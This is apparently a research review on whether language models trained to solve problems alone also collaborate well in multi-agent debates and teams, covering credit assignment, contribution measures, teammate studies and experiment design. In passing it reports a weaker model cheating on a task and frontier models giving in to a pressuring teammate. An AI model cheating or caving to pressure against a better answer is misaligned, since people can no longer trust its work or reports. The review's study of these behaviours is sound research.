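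Other methods estimate a contribution by changing the discussion and checking the result. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) compares the group's result with the result when one agent is absent. This method often improved the mathematical reasoning of a pair of agents, but the gains varied between models and datasets. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) describes re-running the team from a particular message to measure the effect of alternatives to it. ACC-Collab's simulated rounds apply a similar idea one step ahead. These methods assign credit more precisely but require more runs.

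Giving each agent separate credit may matter most when one agent's mistake can spoil the group's result. *COSAC* (2026) tested four very small Qwen models that answered in turn, with rewards ranging from individual correctness to agreement on the correct answer. When the reward required a correct consensus, separate credit raised the final team reward from 0.84 to 0.91. When the reward was individual correctness, a multi-agent version of GRPO scored slightly higher, but the difference was within the margin of error. The experiment was small, with only ten science questions.

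## Whether models that are stronger alone also collaborate better

The training experiments compare a model with an earlier version of itself. Researchers have also compared existing models, measuring each one alone and in a group to see whether the two scores rise together. Some found no relation, while others found that stronger models' scores drop much less when they have to work with a partner. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of solo training, because existing models also differ in size, age and every other part of their training. But they cover many more models than the training experiments, including some of the leading ones of 2026.

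### How much a group loses without one of its models

Feng and colleagues, who trained one model on its group's results, also measured how much existing models contribute to groups. They ran a group, removed one model, ran the group again and recorded the drop in its score:

$$\hat\phi_i = v(N) - v(N\setminus\{i\})$$

Here $v(N)$ is the score of the full group and $v(N\setminus\{i\})$ is its score without model $i$. This is the model's leave-one-out contribution.

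Suppose three models face 100 questions, and the group is right whenever at least one member is right. Model A solves questions 1 to 80, model B solves 1 to 78, and model C solves 31 to 90. Alone they score 80, 78 and 60, and together they score 90. Without C, the group's score drops to 80, so the weakest model contributes 10 points. The two stronger models each contribute nothing, because removing either one leaves a pair that still covers questions 1 to 90.

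Feng and colleagues measured contributions in five pools of three to eight models, using 12 datasets and 12 collaboration methods, which they sorted into three families. Routing sends each question to one model, agentic methods such as debate let models exchange text, and training-based methods train the models or a component that combines their answers. In 12 of the 15 combinations of pool and family, they found no significant relation between a model's solo score and its contribution. In the other three, the rank correlation was at most 0.29, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. All three involved small specialised or academic models, and the pools of general-purpose models showed no significant relation.

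The example suggests one reason why a relation could stay hidden. A and B are redundant, so removing either one costs nothing, although removing both would cost 30 points. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, deals with this by averaging a model's contribution over every order in which the group could form. For model A it is

$$\phi_A = \tfrac13 v(A) + \tfrac16\left[v(AB)-v(B)\right] + \tfrac16\left[v(AC)-v(C)\right] + \tfrac13\left[v(ABC)-v(BC)\right]$$

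which gives 26.7 + 0.3 + 5 + 0 = 32. B gets 31 and C gets 27, so the order now follows the solo scores. That is partly built in, since a third of each value is the solo score itself.

Feng and colleagues define a model's value to a group as its Shapley value but estimate it by leaving one model out, which needs far fewer runs. In a pool small enough to compute both, the two measures' rankings correlated only moderately (0.42). The finding of no relation therefore applies to the leave-one-out measure. That measure is useful for deciding which model to drop from a particular group, but a strong model scores low on it when its partners are also strong.

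A narrow range of ability within a pool could also hide a relation. One pool contains only GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, three leading models with little variation in ability to correlate with collaboration. The highest correlation came from a pool that included separate mathematics and coding models, whose abilities should differ sharply from task to task. However, the pool of seven open models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron and still showed no relation, so a narrow range is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

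Each correlation also combines results from different datasets. Suppose that on an easy dataset, a strong model scores 95 and contributes 1 point, while a weak model scores 90 and contributes 0. On a hard dataset, the strong model scores 30 and contributes 6 points, while the weak model scores 20 and contributes 3. The strong model contributes more on both datasets, but the rank correlation across the four results is −0.6 because both models score higher and contribute less on the easy dataset.

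The significance test has a related weakness. It shuffles results within each model, which leaves each model's average solo score and average contribution unchanged. So it can detect whether a model contributes more where it scores higher, but not whether stronger models contribute more overall. Noise would weaken any relation further, because each contribution is the difference between two group scores. On the 99 test questions of GPQA-Diamond, one question changes a contribution by about one percentage point.

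The study is good evidence that solo scores are a poor guide to which model's removal would hurt a group most. It does not show that a group of stronger models is no better than a group of weaker ones. It is also consistent with the training experiment in the same paper, in which solo training raised a debating group's score. Feng and colleagues combine debate with three other agentic methods and give no separate correlation for it.

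### Two copies with half the facts each

Another approach is to pair a model with a copy of itself and give each copy only half the information. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models this way on 32 kinds of puzzle. In a scheduling puzzle, for example, each agent knows when half the participants are free, and the pair has to find times that suit everyone. The collaboration tax is the score of one agent with all the facts minus the score of the pair.

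A pair could lose points because two partial descriptions are hard to combine, even for one agent. Sun and colleagues therefore added a control in which a single agent receives both halves in the same form the pair sees. The table gives average scores out of 100 for the 11 models.

| Type of puzzle | One agent, merged facts | One agent, both halves | Two agents, one half each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, such as mazes | 74.8 | 69.9 | 42.6 |
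| Relational, such as family trees | 89.7 | 86.9 | 69.7 |
| Constraints, such as schedules | 86.7 | 84.1 | 73.8 |

A single agent scored 3 to 5 points lower when it received the facts in two halves. Dividing the halves between two agents lowered scores by a further 10 to 27 points. This was 80% to 86% of the total loss, so most of the difficulty was in the conversation.

In one street-map puzzle, a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 swapped the rows and columns of its map and reported walls that did not exist. Its partner corrected some coordinates but never challenged the walls, and the pair planned a route around them. Sun and colleagues instructed the models to cite the source of each fact, ask the partner specific questions, write out the combined facts and recheck the answer. These instructions recovered about 38% of the lost score, with a margin of error of 14 points. Since the instructions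 did not change the models themselves, the models must already have had some of the skill they seemed to lack.

Sun and colleagues report that the drop in score from working alone to collaborating shrinks steadily as models become more capable. The weakest models lost roughly half of their solo score. GPT-5 lost far less, averaging 99.4 alone and 93.2 with a copy of itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 94.5 alone and 86.9 with a copy of itself.

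The overall direction is probably right, but the evidence for a steady decline is weaker than it appears. The chart orders the models by the size of their losses, and the paper doesn't rank them separately by ability. Treating the models with the smallest losses as the most capable would be circular. The puzzles were also meant to be easy for one agent, but GPT-4o-mini scored only 57.5 when given all the facts. A model that often makes mistakes alone will also make them in conversation, so its loss reflects both poor coordination and poor problem-solving.

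The size of the loss also depended on the partner. Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano scored 35.2, and much stronger models scored 80.2 to 93.2 with copies of themselves. Pairs of GPT-4.1-nano and a stronger model scored 70.6 to 75.6, lower than two copies of the stronger model but well above the midpoint between the two same-model scores.

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, shows more clearly that being able to solve a problem alone is not enough to collaborate well on it. The study tested 32 models on small mazes. When two agents worked together, each had about half of the squares hidden from it, and they had to agree on every move. Almost all the models did worse with a copy of themselves than alone, including many that solved nearly every maze by themselves.

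Larger models and those trained to reason at length tended to collaborate better, but the small Grok 3 Mini did better with a copy of itself than the larger Grok 3 and Kimi K2 did with theirs. Small distilled models, which are trained on the output of larger ones, had some of the biggest losses when they collaborated. Distillation may therefore pass on the ability to solve a problem more readily than the ability to discuss it.

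OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1-mini could both solve the mazes alone, but o3 did far better in pairs. In its opening message, o3 defined a coordinate system, asked for the missing squares and proposed a next step. GPT-4.1-mini explained the map's symbols but not how it would refer to positions. When Davidson and colleagues had o3 write the opening message for a pair of GPT-4.1-minis, the pair's score rose substantially. o3 had seen only half of the maze when it wrote the message, so it could not have supplied the solution.

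Speaking order also mattered. Together, o3 and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did, where 1 means reaching the goal. Sun and colleagues found a small difference in the opposite direction with GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-nano, so it isn't always better for the stronger model to speak first.

### A calm team and a difficult teammate

Most of the models in those two studies date from 2025 or earlier. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, November 2026) covers newer models and separates the performance lost by working in a team from the performance lost because of a teammate's problem.

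Eighteen models attempted 240 tasks based on accident reports, medical cases, negotiations, programming problems and other sources. Each model attempted a task alone with all the facts, then in a calm team, then in a team where one member caused a problem. That member might push for an unsafe shortcut, withdraw after becoming upset or insist on a bad deal. A script supplied the difficult teammate's lines, and judges chose the next line by labelling the model's last message, so all the models faced much the same behaviour.

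The researchers scored each model only on the tasks it had solved alone. The table shows average scores, out of 100, for seven of the models.

| Model | Tasks solved alone | Calm team | Team with a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 238 | 97.9 | 76.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 227 | 95.9 | 71.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 201 | 88.1 | 59.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 210 | 83.3 | 50.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 212 | 86.1 | 45.9 |
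| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 202 | 86.1 | 39.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 129 | 64.6 | 19.1 |

In one type of task, a model takes over work on which a weaker model has cheated, so there is no calm version. With those tasks left out, GPT-6 Astra lost 2.4 points in a calm team and gpt-oss-120b lost 29. The five frontier models (the flagship models of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic) lost an average of 3.2 points in a calm team and about 25 more because of a teammate's problem. The seven open-weight models lost 17 points in a calm team and another 42 because of the problem.

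The second loss can be large. In one task, a team has to work out who caused a car crash by combining clues that different members hold. Every frontier model named the right driver when the team was calm, but the models did so in only 20% of runs when a teammate with a key clue became upset and went quiet.

Even so, models that were stronger alone generally did better with a difficult teammate. Across all 18 models, the rank correlation calculated from the published figures between tasks solved alone and the final teamwork score is about 0.76. Wu, Pappu and colleagues also conclude that general capability explains much of the score. But the scores of models with nearly the same capability differed by up to 11 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 11 fewer tasks alone than Kimi K3 but scored 14 points higher with a difficult teammate.

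Varying reasoning effort gives a cleaner comparison because the model stays the same. Five of the six models tested improved by 2.7 to 5.7 points with more time to reason, while Kimi K3.1 Pro lost 3.7 points. Models that reasoned more noticed more of what their teammates needed, but they also gave in more often during conflicts.

Conflict was the one area where more capable models tended to do worse. In the conflict tasks, a model and a teammate divide resources, and the goal is the split with the highest combined value. Frontier models found that split every time when they worked alone and could see both sides' needs, and 84% of the time with a calm teammate. When the teammate pushed and threatened to leave, they reached it 14% of the time. In one negotiation, Claude Opus 5.5 proposed the best split, worth 39 points, then accepted one worth 37 after its teammate threatened to walk away.

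The scoring exaggerates the advantage of weaker models here. A model earns half credit for holding firm without reaching the best deal, so one that refused every offer would score 50, close to the top conflict score of 53. The deals that frontier models accepted under pressure also kept 95% of the best combined value on average. Accepting them still resembles the excessive agreement that harms debates. In 62% of the frontier models' failures across all types of task, a judge found signs that the model had recognised the problem before it failed, which suggests that recognising a partner's mistake does not always stop a model from going along with it.

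### Following good reasoning and resisting bad reasoning

None of these team studies measures how well a model evaluates someone else's solution when it can see the whole problem. Li and Goyal came closer by inserting text into a model's reasoning. Some of their best solvers recovered poorly from misleading text, which might suggest that strong models are generally easier to mislead.

Their full results for 15 open models do not support such a general rule. The rank correlation between benchmark scores and recovery, calculated from their table, is −0.21 in mathematics and −0.40 in coding, for which they report 14 models. With so few models, either figure could easily be due to chance. The mathematics correlation shrinks to −0.02 without AM-Thinking-32B and LIMO-32B, two strong solvers that recovered about a third of the time or less.

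A safer reading is that benchmark scores were a poor guide to recovery, and particular training choices may matter more. In controlled experiments, models that learned from a teacher with poor recovery also recovered poorly, even when they trained only on the teacher's correct solutions. Developers who select training examples only for their correct answers could therefore pass on a fragile style of reasoning.

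Li and Goyal also tested whether models could use a stronger model's correct reasoning. They gave each model the first 20% to 80% of that reasoning on problems it had solved at most once in eight attempts. On mathematics problems that were this hard for all ten models tested, no model finished more than 9.2% correctly. Coding scores reached 47.3%, but most of the reasoning supplied already contained the answer.

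Unlike recovery, the use of good reasoning rose with benchmark scores. The rank correlation is 0.81 for the ten models in mathematics and 0.54 for seven in coding. The coding correlation could easily be due to chance. The mathematics correlation is more convincing, but the test included problems that models occasionally solved alone, so some successes may not have come from the guidance.

This fits the idea that knowing a subject helps a model continue a partner's work, but it does not mean that the same knowledge makes the model reject a bad argument. Neither test is a debate, because the inserted text appears as part of the model's own thinking. A model might be more cautious about a wrong answer that clearly came from a peer.

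### Why the results do not contradict each other

The studies measure different things, and one model can do well on some and badly on others. A model's leave-one-out contribution depends on what the other members already know. It can be zero even when the model communicates perfectly, if its partners would have found the same answers without it. Such overlap doesn't affect the collaboration tax, which depends on how well two copies of one model exchange facts that only one of them starts with.

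Split-fact puzzles and debates also differ in how well a group can do. The puzzles compare a pair with a single agent that has all the facts, and the pair usually does worse. Wu, Pappu and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks likewise measure how much working in a team hurts performance, not how much it helps. In a debate, every agent sees the whole question from the start, and the group can do better than its best member if different members solve different questions.

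Split-fact puzzles and debates reward opposite habits. In a split-fact puzzle, a partner's report is often the only source for half of the facts, so accepting it usually makes sense, whereas in a debate an agent can check a partner's answer against the question. A model that accepted whatever it heard could do fairly well at the puzzles and still have very poor retention in a debate, so a small collaboration tax is weak evidence that a model debates well.

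Pairs and teams of stronger models generally score higher, which is some evidence against the strong form of the claim about solo training, that it hardly raises a group's accuracy after discussion. But the models compared differ in many ways, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments that trained a model and tested it in a debate.

The weak form is that solo training does little to change how a model handles a partner's messages. The experiment with a scripted teammate comes closest to testing this, because the partner's behaviour stays nearly constant. Stronger models usually worked better with the scripted teammate, except in conflicts. This is some evidence against the weak form, but only if training to solve problems alone caused their better teamwork.

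### Models that may already have trained in teams

The main confound is that developers may have trained recent models to work in teams. If the same developers also have the strongest solo training, solo strength will appear to make models better collaborators.

At least two developers have described such training. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model from the company General Reasoning. During training, one copy of the model acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight others, which share files and post to a message board. The method applies a single training signal, based on the group's result, to everything the copies wrote. This is a system reward on a much larger scale than in the debate experiments. The paper also reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its Kimi K2.5 model to direct other agents but kept those agents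 fixed, because it was unclear how to divide credit and training was unstable.

After its team training, Avalon-M1 did better with eight hired agents than alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and its average gain across all 16 was 3.6 points. On a test of olympiad-level proofs, its score rose from 23.8% to 39.0%. Zarov and colleagues also put Nemotron 3 Super, which another developer had trained from the same base model, into the same kind of organisation, and it scored lower than it did alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. Later training can therefore determine whether a team helps or harms models that share a base.

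However, Avalon-M1 had practised with these tools and Nemotron had not, so the difference may come partly from knowing how to use the message board and hire agents, which would not help in an unfamiliar team. Most of the gain also came from extra computation, since a single Avalon-M1 agent that could write as much text as the whole organisation recovered about four fifths of it. The organisation's main advantage was reaching similar scores in about a third of the time.

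Team training could have affected the newest models most. The study by Feng and colleagues and the teammate study both include later Kimi models, which may have received training like K2.5's. Thirteen of the 18 models in the teammate study came out in September or October 2026, and newer models scored higher. Solo ability and any practice in teams could both have increased in newer models. None of the comparisons of existing models separates those with team training from those without it.

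The confound is less likely to explain the older results. Davidson and colleagues tested models available in 2025, and the larger and more deliberate ones already tended to collaborate better. Li and Goyal chose models whose developers had trained them to reason alone, and found almost no link between benchmark scores and resistance to misleading text. Being stronger alone therefore probably helps models exchange information and build on good work, but we have much less reason to expect it to protect them from a partner's mistakes.

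## How to separate the two effects in an experiment

Unlike comparisons of existing models, an experiment can isolate the effect of solo training by training copies of one model differently and taking the same measurements on each. The debate gain, the most obvious measurement, can be misleading on its own.

### Why the debate gain misleads

Take two invented models with equal discussion skill. Each keeps 95% of its right answers and corrects 20% of its wrong ones, but one starts at 60% accuracy and the other at 70%. Their accuracy after discussion is

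$$0.60 \times 0.95 + 0.40 \times 0.20 = 0.650$$

$$0.70 \times 0.95 + 0.30 \times 0.20 = 0.725$$

The weaker model gains 5 points and the stronger one 2.5, or 8.3% and 3.6% of their initial accuracy. The stronger model gains less only because it had fewer errors to correct and more right answers to lose, but the percentages make it look less than half as good at discussion. A model with the same skill that started at 80% would gain nothing. Dividing the gain by the share of answers that were initially wrong still makes the stronger model look worse, at 8.3% compared with 12.5% for the weaker one.

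This weakens one piece of evidence for the original claim, the small percentage improvement during discussion that Estornell and colleagues found for solo-trained Llama models. If solo training had raised the accuracy of those models' first answers, this measure would make their discussions look worse than they were. On BoolQ, the measure is instead biased against ACC-Collab, whose actor started ahead of the solo-trained models, so any larger percentage improvement by ACC-Collab there is harder to dismiss.

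The same problem appears in the results of Feng and colleagues. Before training, the debating group scored 9.0 points more than Qwen did alone. This lead was 7.0 points after training with system reward and 7.7 after solo GRPO. Judged by this lead, training for the group's success harmed collaboration more than solo training did, even though it produced the group with the highest score. The lead shrank because, as Feng and colleagues note, a model that makes fewer errors leaves its partners fewer to correct.

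Faulty first answers can also inflate the debate gain. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of SDRL-trained Qwen3 4B agents from five to seven, they had to shorten the responses to fit the model's context window, which cut off some answers. The accuracy of the initial vote fell from 54.2% to 51.0%. The debate gain rose from 3.5 to 6.1 points, although accuracy after the debate fell slightly, from 57.7% to 57.1%.

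### Four ways to train the same model

A better experiment compares four copies of one starting model. One gets no further training, one gets solo training, one gets collaboration training, and one gets both. Researchers measure each copy's initial accuracy and then run the full debate.

In the invented results below, solo training raises initial accuracy from 60% to 70%. Collaboration training raises the correction rate from 20% to 35% and the retention rate from 95% to 97%. Solo training doesn't change the correction or retention rate, and collaboration training doesn't change initial accuracy.

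| Training | Initial accuracy | Accuracy after debate | Debate gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0 | 65.0 | 5.0 |
| Solo | 70.0 | 72.5 | 2.5 |
| Collaboration | 60.0 | 72.2 | 12.2 |
| Both | 70.0 | 78.4 | 8.4 |

The interaction measures whether one kind of training changes the benefit of the other. Write $Y_{sc}$ for accuracy after debate, where $s$ is 1 with solo training and 0 without it, and $c$ does the same for collaboration training. Then

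$$I = (Y_{11} - Y_{01}) - (Y_{10} - Y_{00})$$

Here solo training adds 7.5 points by itself and 6.2 points on top of collaboration training, so the interaction is −1.3 points. A negative value might suggest that the two kinds of training interfere with each other, but these numbers assume that they don't. The shortfall comes from headroom again. If solo training changes only initial accuracy, by $\Delta a$, and collaboration training changes only retention and correction, by $\Delta r$ and $\Delta k$, the interaction works out as

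$$I = \Delta a\,(\Delta r - \Delta k) = 0.10 \times (0.02 - 0.15) = -0.013$$

Researchers should therefore also calculate the interaction for correction and retention separately. In this example, both would be zero.

### Matching the amount of training

The arms should train on the same questions, with the same number of generated tokens and the same number of model updates. These goals conflict in practice because discussion produces more text per question than answering alone.

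The shortened SDRL run that Liu and colleagues compared with their full solo baseline illustrates the conflict. It updated the model at most 3,000 times, slightly fewer than the baseline's 3,200. But it made fewer passes through the training set of about 17,000 questions. Counting repeats, it trained on 32,000 questions, compared with 51,200 for the baseline. SDRL therefore had less practice at giving first answers, which makes its better result after debate more convincing.

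Counting responses still matches computation only roughly. A revised answer may be longer or shorter than a first answer, and a model must read the other solutions before writing it. DAPO also discards some questions, and generating answers to them takes as much computation as generating useful answers. Researchers should count all generated tokens, including discarded ones, and report how many tokens the models read.

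If the arm with both kinds of training gets the full amount of each, it trains twice as much as the arms with only one kind, and the extra training alone could explain a better result. Halving each kind would equalise the totals, but the interaction formula would no longer apply because it compares full amounts. One solution is to keep the full amounts and add two arms, one with twice the solo training and one with twice the collaboration training. If the arm with both kinds does better than these two, the combination itself is useful.

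### Keeping the first answers the same

In question-only testing, a trained model answers the question without seeing any discussion. This checks whether better knowledge of the task could explain a larger gain from debate. Park and colleagues found almost no change on ANLI, as on GSM8K. The untrained model scored 45.1% on ANLI, and the two trained versions scored 45.8% and 45.3%.

MAPoRL gives each turn its own small set of trainable parameters. In the main experiment, training began with the second turn, so the untrained model wrote the first answers in both arms. The trained models therefore could not start from better answers.

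The second turn is therefore especially informative, because trained and untrained agents were revising the same kind of first answers. In the test of transfer from ANLI to GSM8K, both groups scored 67.7% in the first turn. In the second, the untrained group scored 68.8% and the trained group 71.2%, a difference of 2.4 points. The difference grew to 8.0 points in the third turn, partly because the untrained group fell to 64.0%. By then, the trained agents were also reading better answers from one another, so the 8.0-point difference reflects both their better revision and the better answers they had to work with.

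Testing models on the question alone can miss gains in problem-solving, because the trained parameters had only been used on prompts that contained a discussion and might help only there. To check this, researchers can show each model its own first answer and ask for a revision without any peer responses. Any improvement that remains comes from a second attempt.

When Sun and colleagues measured the collaboration tax, they similarly let their single agent review its answer and change it before the program scored it. Otherwise the pair would have had several chances to notice a mistake and the single agent only one.

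### Giving every model the same messages

Even with equal first answers, a trained group can do better because its members write clearer messages. To isolate how a model uses messages, researchers can collect a first answer and several peer responses for each question in advance, preferably from a model outside the experiment, and put the same text into every arm's prompt. Each model then writes one revised answer. Because the initial errors and peer responses are the same for every model, the correction and retention rates are directly comparable. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used fixed conversations to test persuasion-balanced training, but they did not include a solo-trained model.

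Freezing a model's partners is not a substitute for fixing the messages they send. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, the trained Qwen's partners kept the same parameters throughout, but after the first round of a debate they were responding to what Qwen had written. A better first answer from Qwen could therefore lead its partners to send better messages.

Even when the peers' messages are fixed, a model can correct a wrong first answer by ignoring them and solving the question again. Running the test with and without the messages separates this from using the peers' work. In an invented example, an untrained model corrects a wrong supplied answer 20% of the time with the messages and 8% without them. After solo training, the rates are 32% and 20%. This rise would contradict the weak form of the claim, that solo training leaves correction largely unchanged. But the messages add 12 points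 both before and after training, so the model has become better at solving the question again and no better at using its peers' work.

Fixed messages also don't test whether a model can write something that helps a partner. To test this, researchers can have each arm write messages about the same set of answers, then have one unchanged model read them and revise. A message that states the right answer will often help, so the test is worth repeating with the final answers removed from the messages.

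### The errors that remain and the peers who respond

In a live debate, correction and retention rates can change even if a model's discussion skill does not. Consider a hypothetical model that initially gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. During debate, it corrects 35% of its 20 easy errors and 5% of its 20 hard ones, so its overall correction rate is 20%. Solo training then teaches it to answer ten of those easy questions correctly before the debate. It corrects the remaining easy and hard errors at the same rates as before, but its overall rate falls to 15% because most of the remaining errors are hard.

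Better peers raise a model's correction rate. Suppose a model with two peers corrects 5% of its errors when neither peer is right, 30% when one is right and 60% when both are. If those situations make up 50%, 30% and 20% of its errors, it corrects 23.5% overall. Now suppose training the whole group changes those shares to 30%, 40% and 30%. The correction rate rises to 31.5%, although the model responds to each situation exactly as before.

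In both examples, researchers can fix the problem by having the starting model attempt every question many times before any training, then sorting the questions by how often it succeeds. They can then report correction and retention for each level of difficulty and each number of correct peers. If they used the trained models instead, the questions would be sorted differently in each arm.

### Following the reasons or the majority

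A model can have good correction and retention rates just by adopting the most common answer, because the majority is often right. A test therefore has to separate the effect of how many peers support an answer from the effect of how good their reasons are. Researchers can show the model three solutions, two that agree on a wrong answer and one that reaches the right answer by sound reasoning. They should also include cases where the majority is right, because a model that always sided with the minority would do well on the first kind of case. In a third condition, the minority is still correct, but the model sees only the final answers.

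The invented accuracy figures below, in per cent, show how three types of model would differ.

| What the model does | Right majority | Right minority | Right minority, answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the majority | 95 | 10 | 10 |
| Weighs the reasons | 90 | 70 | 35 |
| Ignores its peers | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Without the last column, a strong solver that ignored its peers could be mistaken for one that weighed their reasoning. The order of the solutions should be randomized, as it was in SDRL's frequency-based training pairs. Prompts should also leave out outside scores, such as the verifier's estimates in MAPoRL, because a model can follow them without reading the reasoning.

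Park and colleagues tested bonuses for revising answers well, and counted changes of answer separately according to whether the majority of the other agents was right. With a bonus for following a right majority, changes from right to wrong against such a majority fell from 5.3% to 2.7%. A bonus for resisting a wrong majority had almost no effect, since changes from wrong to right exceeded changes from right to wrong by 6.8 percentage points both with and without it. The paper reports a 2.6% improvement here, but the percentages it gives do not support this.

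These shares show which changes became more common, but not how often an agent with a right answer kept it when the majority was wrong. Calculating that rate would also require counting the answers that stayed the same.

### New partners, tasks and protocols

Swapping a model's partner shows whether its skill depends on the partner it trained with, but only if the new partner is unfamiliar. In ACC-Collab, only the trained actor got an unfamiliar partner, because the critic was paired with an untrained actor, as it had been in training.

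Partner swaps are hard to interpret if the new partner is also stronger or weaker. To avoid this, debate researchers could pair models from separate runs of the same training method, as Qu and colleagues did in their cooking game but not in their debate experiment. These models should be about equally able, so a drop in accuracy would suggest that each had adapted to the habits of its training partner. Tests with models from other developers would show whether the skill carries over to partners that write and reason differently.

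Testing on new tasks helps to separate discussion skill from knowledge of the training questions, and testing with new protocols shows whether a model has learned only one routine. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3 4B in a sparse debate, where each agent reads only some of its peers' responses, and in a centralised one, where one agent combines the responses. The solo-trained model gained 2.6 points in the sparse debate and 2.9 in the centralised one, compared with 0.1 in the ordinary debate. SDRL gained 5.2 and 5.5 points, so its advantage over solo training was 2.6 points in both, down from 3.4 in the ordinary debate. Results from the ordinary debate alone would have suggested that solo-trained models gain almost nothing from discussion, but the protocol partly explains why the gain was so small.

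### A vote with the same number of tokens

Five agents that each answer once and revise once write ten responses, but researchers often compare the debate with a vote among only the five first answers. If there are two options and each answer is independently right 60% of the time, a vote among five answers is right 68.3% of the time. A vote among ten, with ties broken at random, is right 73.3% of the time. In that case, a debate would have to beat the five-answer vote by 5 points just to match a vote among ten independent answers.

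The largest average gain from debate in SDRL's main five-agent experiment was about that size, at 4.9 points with Qwen3 8B. Real models repeat their mistakes, so five more votes would probably add less than in this calculation. When Liu and colleagues tested the same model without debate, a vote among 32 attempts (four on MATH-500) averaged 65.0%, compared with 61.6% after the debate. But the tests without debate used different evaluation software and usually many more attempts, so they don't show which method is better with the same amount of compute.

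The fairest vote to compare with a debate uses as many answers as the debate's token budget allows. Comparing debate with this vote shows whether discussion is a good use of those tokens, but not whether training improved discussion. SDRL can prepare models for debate better than solo training does, even if voting reaches the same accuracy with fewer tokens.

### How many questions and training runs

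Researchers should compare arms question by question, because all the arms answer the same questions. Let $d$ be the share of questions that only one of two arms gets right, and $\delta$ the difference in accuracy between them. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of questions needed is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{d} + 0.84\sqrt{d - \delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{7.85\,d}{\delta^2}$$

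If the arms disagree in this way on 15% of questions, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,300 questions. GSM8K, with 1,319 test questions, is just large enough. Without pairing, two arms at 70% and 73% would need about 3,550 questions each. At the same 15% disagreement, a paired comparison can reliably detect a difference of about 5 points on the 500 questions of MATH-500, and about 11 points on the 99 questions in Feng and colleagues' GPQA-Diamond test.

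Interactions require more data because they compare two differences. If those differences vary independently, detecting a 3-point interaction takes about 2,600 questions, and detecting the 1.3-point interaction in the invented experiment would take about 14,000. Running each debate several times makes each question's score more precise but does not add questions. Researchers should average the repeated runs for each question before comparing the arms, and treat the answers of agents in the same debate as correlated.

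Feng and colleagues published confidence intervals for system reward and marked the scores whose whole interval lay above the untrained group's score. In debate, two of the eight tasks had such scores. This method treats the untrained group's score as exact, although it comes from the same limited set of questions. It also ignores the pairing of scores by question, which could have made the comparison more precise. A confidence interval for the average per-question difference between the groups would fix both problems.

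More questions cannot reveal whether a training method worked well only by luck. Training the same model twice, with different random seeds, produces two somewhat different models. If $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation of accuracy between such runs, $m$ the number of runs per arm and $\sigma_d$ the standard deviation of the paired differences between questions, the standard error of a difference between two arms is roughly

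$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_d^2}{n}}$$

Suppose accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With one run per arm, the standard error of the difference between arms is at least 2.1 points, however many questions the test contains, so a 3-point difference could easily be due to chance. Five runs per arm reduce that part of the error to about 1 point. The estimate of 1,300 questions does not account for this variation, so it is a minimum.

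### Controls in the main studies

The four main training studies cover different parts of this design and together include every arm. However, researchers cannot combine their results in one interaction formula, because the studies used different models, questions and protocols.

| Control | Estornell and colleagues | Park and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
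| Untrained models in discussion | Yes, but without actor and critic roles | Yes | No | Yes |
| Solo-trained models in discussion | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Collaboration training by itself | Yes, possibly with some practice at first answers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Solo and collaboration training combined | No | No | Yes | No |
| Accuracy before discussion | In plots only | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a separate test |
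| Same peer messages for every model | No | Nearly, in the second turn | No | No |
| Partner swap | Yes | No | Yes, in mixed groups | No, they retrained Qwen for new partners |
| New tasks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New protocols | No | Only a larger group | Yes | Yes |
| Vote with as many tokens as the debate | No | No | No | No |
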